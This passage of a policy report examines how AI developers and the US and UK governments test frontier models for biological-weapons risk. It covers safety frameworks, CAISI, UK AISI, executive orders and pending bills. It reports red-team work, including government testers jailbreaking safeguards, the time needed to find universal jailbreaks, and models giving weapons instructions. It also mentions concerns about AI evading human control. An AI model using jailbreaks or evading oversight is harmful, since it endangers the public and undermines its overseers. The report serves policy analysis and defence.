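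This is a good argument against a permanent pass mark, but it doesn't justify leaving the standard of evidence undefined. A company could state beforehand that, for example, a threefold uplift in a laboratory trial would count as crossing its threshold, and publicly revise that figure as the tests improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported an "emerging industry consensus" in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), and the lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly close. Agreement on wording would be more useful if companies also agreed on what evidence would show that a threshold has been crossed.

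The numbers in these frameworks tend to measure refusals. Meta's example of a standard for releasing a model above its lowest risk level is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a set of requests that includes some for information useful for biological weapons, and at least 40% under adversarial attack. A model could meet both criteria while unsafely answering one in five plain requests and three in five of those disguised to get past its safeguards. Meta may raise the figures for riskier models, and its actual results can be much better. Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Spark, released in April, refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. Still, the published minimum is low for a model that Meta has already judged capable of contributing to a catastrophe.

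### The developer marks its own test

A developer has a financial and reputational stake in releasing a model, and its own staff decide whether the evidence should stop the release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes much of the April update but finds that the policy relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

Anthropic plans for more outside review than most developers do, but its requirement is narrow. It must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Crossing CB-2 doesn't trigger this requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request a review at any time. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check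 of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

Companies answer that their staff know the models best and that full results contain dangerous details. They also have internal checks. Anthropic gives its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously. Meta keeps some of its tests away from the teams that train its models, so that nobody tunes a model to pass them. These checks make it harder for one executive to hide a result, but employees share the company's commercial interests, and outsiders still have to treat their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

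Anthropic argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. It says no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for the kind of public review it has in mind, so its objection to outside judgement is mostly practical.

### Rules that can change

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

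For CB-2, the gap between the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is large. The recommendation calls for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, including security roughly at RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state-level hackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for CB-1. Its firmest promises to delay development apply only to models that cross its AI research threshold, and only in certain competitive situations. For other models, including those that are dangerous only in biology, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

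Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but the public can no longer rely on the original if-then promise when it would be hardest for Anthropic to keep.

Other companies have rewritten their rules as well:

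- In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version has no such score, and allows a High model once OpenAI judges the risk sufficiently minimised.
- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. Version 2 heads the same entry "Develop with Mitigations", although Meta still makes further development conditional on acceptable risk.
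- xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. The version of June 2026 contains no such figure.

Some revisions make a policy stricter. Meta's first framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The second also counts a substantial contribution, so a model can reach the thresholds more easily. Google added its lower tracked level for CBRN risks in April 2026. Companies also argue, correctly, that a policy from 2023 could not have anticipated today's models. Anthropic's board must approve each new version of its policy, and the company publishes the version with a list of changes by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see the changes but cannot stop them, and may get very little notice before they take effect.

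### Late and thin system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Critics objected to the delay, and then to how little the card revealed about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google replied that it had tested the model for safety, and that the release was experimental and documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk from any dangerous capabilities it had.

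xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and although they worked for competitors, anyone could confirm that the card was missing. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August, after the model had been in public use for weeks. Until then, outsiders had only the adviser's word that the tests had taken place, and no results to examine.

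The current policies still leave room for delay. Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but sets no date. Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the equivalent requirement for models used only inside the company covers AI research and loss of control, not biology. US state laws and the EU's AI Act have added legally binding publication or reporting duties, although the EU's Code of Practice, one way to comply with the Act, is voluntary.

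Even a card published on time can be hard to use. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining chemical and biological risk is acceptable for use within Meta's own AI service. A reader can follow the argument, but the standard for "acceptable" is Meta's own framework, and Meta's officers decide what that framework requires.

### When competitors are less careful

In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

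Google makes the comparison part of its ordinary decisions. When it judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Google thus measures a model's capabilities against a world without generative AI, but may take competitors' models into account when deciding whether to release it.

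The reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker will choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, but it works badly if every company follows it. Three companies could each release a poorly protected model and claim to add little risk because the other two models are available. An attacker who failed with one model could try the next. The argument also depends on the company judging a competitor's model accurately, though it usually has no access to a version without safeguards.

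Anthropic uses similar reasoning, with some limits. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if other models pose the same risk. This acknowledgment does not prevent the release, but it gives governments a clearer account of the danger than a statement that the model is no worse than its rivals.

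### What the frameworks have achieved

Some developers have added safeguards before they had proof of danger. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant biological threshold. These protections include classifiers and tighter security for the model. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party digest, Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. By then the company had been running the protections for months and had tested them against real users. It might still not have activated them if it had required a conclusive laboratory trial first.

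This kind of precaution is easier for a company to take when the safeguards do little harm to its business. A classifier mostly inconveniences a small number of biologists, whereas cancelling a launch could cost the company a large part of its revenue. The biological cases so far are therefore better evidence that companies will add filters than that they will hold back a finished model.

The frameworks have also given outside testers a recognised role. SecureBio had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its finding led OpenAI to correct a failure in the model's refusals before release. Although OpenAI chose the tester and supplied the access, a review of the published card could not have led to this correction.

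Finally, a written threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Critics could question the CB-2 decision because Anthropic had published the definition and recorded that it changed. They have less basis for questioning xAI's decisions. Its current framework requires the company to find a model's risk acceptable before release but gives no biological threshold that outsiders could use to check that finding.

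## Voluntary testing by the United States federal government

In October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump cancelled the directive less than 15 months later, and no similar federal requirement has replaced it. Companies now let federal scientists test their models under voluntary agreements, and the public learns very little of what those scientists find about the models' biological capabilities.

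### The duty that lapsed

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reports that companies had to share safety results with federal agencies if their models might threaten national security or public health. The order called such models "dual-use foundation models". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quotes the definition, which covered broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

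The order also set interim training-compute thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Biological sequence models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed them. Most AI systems fell outside the duty, though agencies could widen it by changing the technical conditions, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

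Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies' reports also had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Companies that had run none had nothing to report on this subject at that stage. This requirement gave officials test results, but no access to the models and no authority to delay a release.

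Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Congress has not written a similar duty into law. As of October 2026, it had passed no AI law, and policy relied mainly on pledges and executive orders, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The government can still use powers created for other purposes to stop a model, but no rule connects those powers to test results. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes it to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. The department's testers seem to have examined the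 model only days before it went offline, and they had little effect on the outcome. Neither Reuters nor Transformer links the decision to a biological test.

### How a federal test works

Those testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead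 of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and these continue under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Meta, which released Muse Spark in April 2026, is not among the five, although Tom's Hardware describes them as every major frontier developer in the country.

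The company then gives CAISI access to the model, often before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. SecureBio's screening task with GPT-6.2 Astra depended on the same kind of access. But NIST does not say that every developer supplies such versions, and it does not name the companies or models involved.

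CAISI convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government may join a test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators with security clearances could compare a model's advice on biology with what the government knows about real weapons programmes.

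After testing a model, CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to change. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements". CAISI has no say in whether or when the company releases the model. Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the AI companies or the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to it.

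An advantage of voluntary testing is that a company that wants help may give testers a model without safeguards and explain how it works, while one that expects penalties has a reason to share as little as the law allows. But the company can also end a voluntary arrangement when testers find a problem it doesn't want to hear about.

### What is known about the biological tests

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Readers cannot tell from the total how thorough the evaluations were or, because NIST gives no breakdown by subject, how many dealt with biology.

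Tom's Hardware lists biosecurity among CAISI's core subjects, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI published some biological results in 2024, from tests it ran jointly with its British counterpart. Since the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June 2026, the public has had to rely on the little that developers choose to report. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since it could have reported them privately or tested something else.

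The newest benchmark from CAISI's work, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, developed it with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025 and released it in October 2026. It consists of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

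Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem scores only the models' own answers, so it cannot measure uplift in the strict sense. Her example question, how to synthesise a protein, is close to biology, but a DualChem score does not show whether a model could help someone grow or modify a pathogen.

The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale says it could build similar tests in other fields, but it declined to discuss its other work with CAISI. There is no public evidence of a biological version, though one may be in preparation.

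### A federal order about hacking

The White House's expansion of federal testing in 2026 concentrated on cyber capabilities. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had postponed a 21 May ceremony because of concerns that the original text could make American companies less competitive, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

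*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that the executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

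This test does not cover biology. A model that is mediocre at finding software flaws but excellent at helping novices grow viruses could fall well below the threshold, and the order would give its developer no reason to offer it for review. Most strong general-purpose models are good at both, so the government might get early access to a model because of its hacking ability and have biologists examine it too. However, the order's stated test does not require a biological review, and a specialised biological model would almost certainly fall outside the test.

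The order also called for a detailed framework, which could have extended beyond cyber capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin to use it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. The framework probably covers only cyber capabilities, as the order does, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the text is secret.

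Outsiders may not learn which models have been reviewed, because neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on 10 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". On the day the article appeared, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, a danger that the government's main new testing programme was not designed to measure.

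The administration is keeping the programme voluntary to avoid slowing innovation. Trump called off the first signing for this reason, and the White House believes that the United States must stay ahead of China. Keeping the test questions secret is also easy to defend, but it is harder to justify not telling the public which subjects the tests cover.

Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider is in a position to catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments, because these centres do not depend on developers' money. The case for such a check would be stronger if the government ever added biology to the same process, because biology is further from the NSA's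 expertise.

### Leadership, silence and the White House

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his tenure. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. Having worked for a company he would have to evaluate was a potential conflict of interest, but Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

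In May, the Commerce Department took down without explanation the part of its website that described CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI stopped publishing assessments in June. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that members of Congress were asking about it by August. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

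Information hazards could justify some of this silence about biology, but they would not explain withholding the fact that CAISI had tested a model for biological risk, the kind of access it had, or its overall conclusion. The halt also extended beyond biology.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously in the November story, also said that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, including those about biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

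The June export controls give some support to the second view because CAISI's testers had little influence on the decision, which was made by people around the president. Reporting directly to the White House might have gotten the testers heard. But it would also give their findings to people with a political interest in the result, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare the White House's announcements with the original findings.

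The reporting line is part of a wider shift towards the national-security side of government. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's engagement with AI, according to Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that this frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and argues that decisions with such large public consequences should be explained publicly. His comments appear in the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a fuller, Spanish-language version of the November story.

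CAISI also has limited money. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for it, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. This has to cover cyber, chemical and biological work, tests of foreign models and CAISI's other duties, so a large laboratory trial in biology would compete with all of these for funding.

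### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Trump had asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

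An auditor under the accord might check that a company had run the biological tests its own policy calls for. Judging whether the tests were good would require biologists and access to the model without safeguards, and a company decides how much access to give the firm it hires. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights organisation, asks what role is left for government testers if the government also encourages companies to build their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. For biology, the best answer is probably that government testers have classified knowledge and don't depend on the developer for money. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, says outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

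### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Of the current bills, it comes closest to a compulsory federal biological test. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to review the model for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline.

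This would let one agency compel access to a model, evaluate it and restrict its release, which no federal body can now do for biology. The deadline would limit the kind of evidence the NSA could collect. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so the agency would have to rely on faster tests or on studies of earlier models. It would also need biologists, probably from other agencies.

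Another proposal, a draft bill that senators were negotiating in September, would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October, which is summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The House's main bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic has also offered lawmakers its own draft.

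| Proposal | Who would test or check | Risk it names | Power over a model | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, before release | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological | Deployment generally depends on following NSA recommendations | In House committees, November |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Catastrophic risk | Commerce could suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Under revision, November |
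| Senate draft | Commerce could demand proof of reasonable steps | Catastrophic risk | Government could block unsafe models | Under negotiation, September |
| Cantwell framework | Government and independent experts | Includes chemical and biological threats | Audits must confirm safeguards before release | Published outline, October |
| Anthropic draft | Developers and registered independent evaluators | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | A federal judge could suspend a model at Commerce's request | Draft shown to lawmakers, October |

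The emergency powers in two of these proposals may be hard to use for biology. The FRONTIER Act requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft requires a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A biological evaluation measures capability, not whether anyone is planning an attack, so a developer could accept an alarming result and still reasonably argue that the risk was not imminent. A power triggered by a measured capability would suit this evidence better, but the government would have to define the threshold, which developers have struggled to do.

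Anthropic's draft would let evaluators take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. It would also require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. No federal agency currently has a right to such warnings from private testers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

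A bill can also be strict without affecting biological tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing, so no test result, however worrying, would trigger the power.

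The most practical proposal for CAISI is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June. It would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. A president would find it harder to abolish CAISI, but companies could still decline to take part in its tests. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

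Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a bill Trump opposed would need the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. His June order disclaims mandatory licensing, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI development, so he could well veto a compulsory review before release.

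Congress can hold committee hearings without the president's signature. Lawmakers are likely to ask which evaluations CAISI now carries out and how the departures have affected its capacity and independence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). They could also ask how many of its tests have covered biology, and how many of those used a model without safeguards.

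## Voluntary testing by the United Kingdom and joint work between institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same job as CAISI, with about eight times the budget but no more legal power. It is part of a government department. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some had been weapons inspectors or public-health researchers. Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so UK AISI depends on American-owned companies to share their models.

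### Access without a statute

The institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he also said the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

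Voluntary testing benefits companies because it can reveal vulnerabilities before attackers find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models.

This goodwill did not secure UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according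 to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

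The American request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The concern is hacking, but withholding a model for that reason also keeps it from biologists. The official said the United States had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so either American agencies had finished with that model first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

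### Testing ability and safeguards separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treated models' chemical and biological ability separately from their safeguards in its first published results, in May 2024. It found that even basic jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get past those safeguards, worked on the public models it tested.

Measuring a model's ability requires a helpful-only version, while testing its safeguards requires a version with the protections the developer plans for public release. Neither result alone is enough to judge the risk of a release, because a very capable model may be well protected and a weakly protected one may not be capable enough to be dangerous.

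A well-documented example is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which the company treated as High in biology when it released it in July 2025. In May, UK AISI had begun attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it later did the same for GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and some of the internal policies on what to block, and could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. When an attack succeeded, the testers could investigate whether the policy had a gap or the monitor had misread the request, which an outsider with only the public product could not do.

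UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some with engineering changes and others by retraining classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. Anthropic also gave UK AISI and CAISI access to its safeguards, and Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that UK AISI highlighted the "deep system access" developers had provided. These accounts show that government testers can improve a product before and after its launch, but they omit how many serious weaknesses remained, and the companies chose which findings to describe.

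No British law specifies how long before a release a developer must give UK AISI a model, or which version. UK AISI had weeks to test ChatGPT agent's safeguards, but a developer could offer it only days with the next model, or access to only the production version.

Some safeguards have become much harder to break. In its trends report of December 2025, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse (a method that works across many harmful requests) in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. The institute had tested more than 30 models by then and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Seven hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but probably not a patient, skilled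 group, especially if someone who finds a jailbreak shares it.

The institute has also said that it got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. This shows that the safeguards failed, but determining whether the instructions would work requires the capability tests.

### Who learns the results

The developer gets the most detailed findings because it needs the exact prompts to fix a weakness. UK AISI is part of the government, so it can advise ministers directly. On 29 November 2026, it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. UK AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems,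 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The passages Burnham quoted to a committee of MPs were about losing control of AI, not biology, but UK AISI could send him a biological warning the same way.

The public learns much more about UK AISI's cyber tests than about its biological ones. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest simulated cyberattack. The test had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute named the models, described the simulated network and said it had run the test without the usual safeguards. Information hazards justify part of the difference in disclosure, but UK AISI could safely say whether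 its conclusion about a model's biological ability agreed with the developer's.

CAISI has published no assessments since June, so UK AISI is now the more open of the two. But UK AISI cannot publish findings it has agreed to keep confidential, and if it broke such an agreement, the developer could refuse to share its next model. It also cannot demand a model or delay a release. If its biologists thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the developer and warn ministers. Ministers could then put pressure on the company, but no law lets them stop a release because of a biological test.

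### Voluntary testing or a law

The government argues that the voluntary system already achieves what a law would aim to achieve. Narayan says ministers care more about the safety outcome than the mechanism, and would legislate if the current arrangements no longer protected the public. The government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use, through existing regulators in each sector, and believes this encourages investment. UK AISI can also change its tests as models change, without waiting for Parliament.

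Regulating AI at the point of use works poorly for biological weapons, because the person who causes harm may have no licence, employer or regulator. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related criticism in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It said that British law mostly places responsibility on those who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it. The committee's press release adds that UK AISI "has no statutory power", according to Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator able to enforce them. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress, so a bill based on its report would not necessarily include biological testing.

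The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came closer to the subject in November. Its list of gaps in British regulation includes the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. UK AISI already provides some independent verification, but only for models that companies agree to share.

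The Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, it had published neither a bill nor a consultation about 20 months later, and there was still no government AI bill in September 2026, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports. Two narrower measures have appeared since then:

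- The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel, the human rights committee's chair, introduced in September as a private member's bill. It would ban AI systems able to cause serious damage to national security by disabling or evading human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A model that was merely excellent at helping people grow viruses would not meet this definition. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but it had no government support, and few such bills become law.
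- Government amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Narayan announced on 12 October. They would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The announcement did not include compulsory biological tests before release.

A British law requiring developers to give testers access to their models would have helped little in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make the United States allow the model's export, and the US government had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. A company facing conflicting rules from the two governments might launch late in Britain or not at all. A law would help more when a company was reluctant to share a model, or when UK AISI and the developer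 disagreed about a result.

Burnham also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester compact", by November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His principles include independent verification. The United States, which has the most important developers, may not agree to the compact, because Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

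### The October 2026 money

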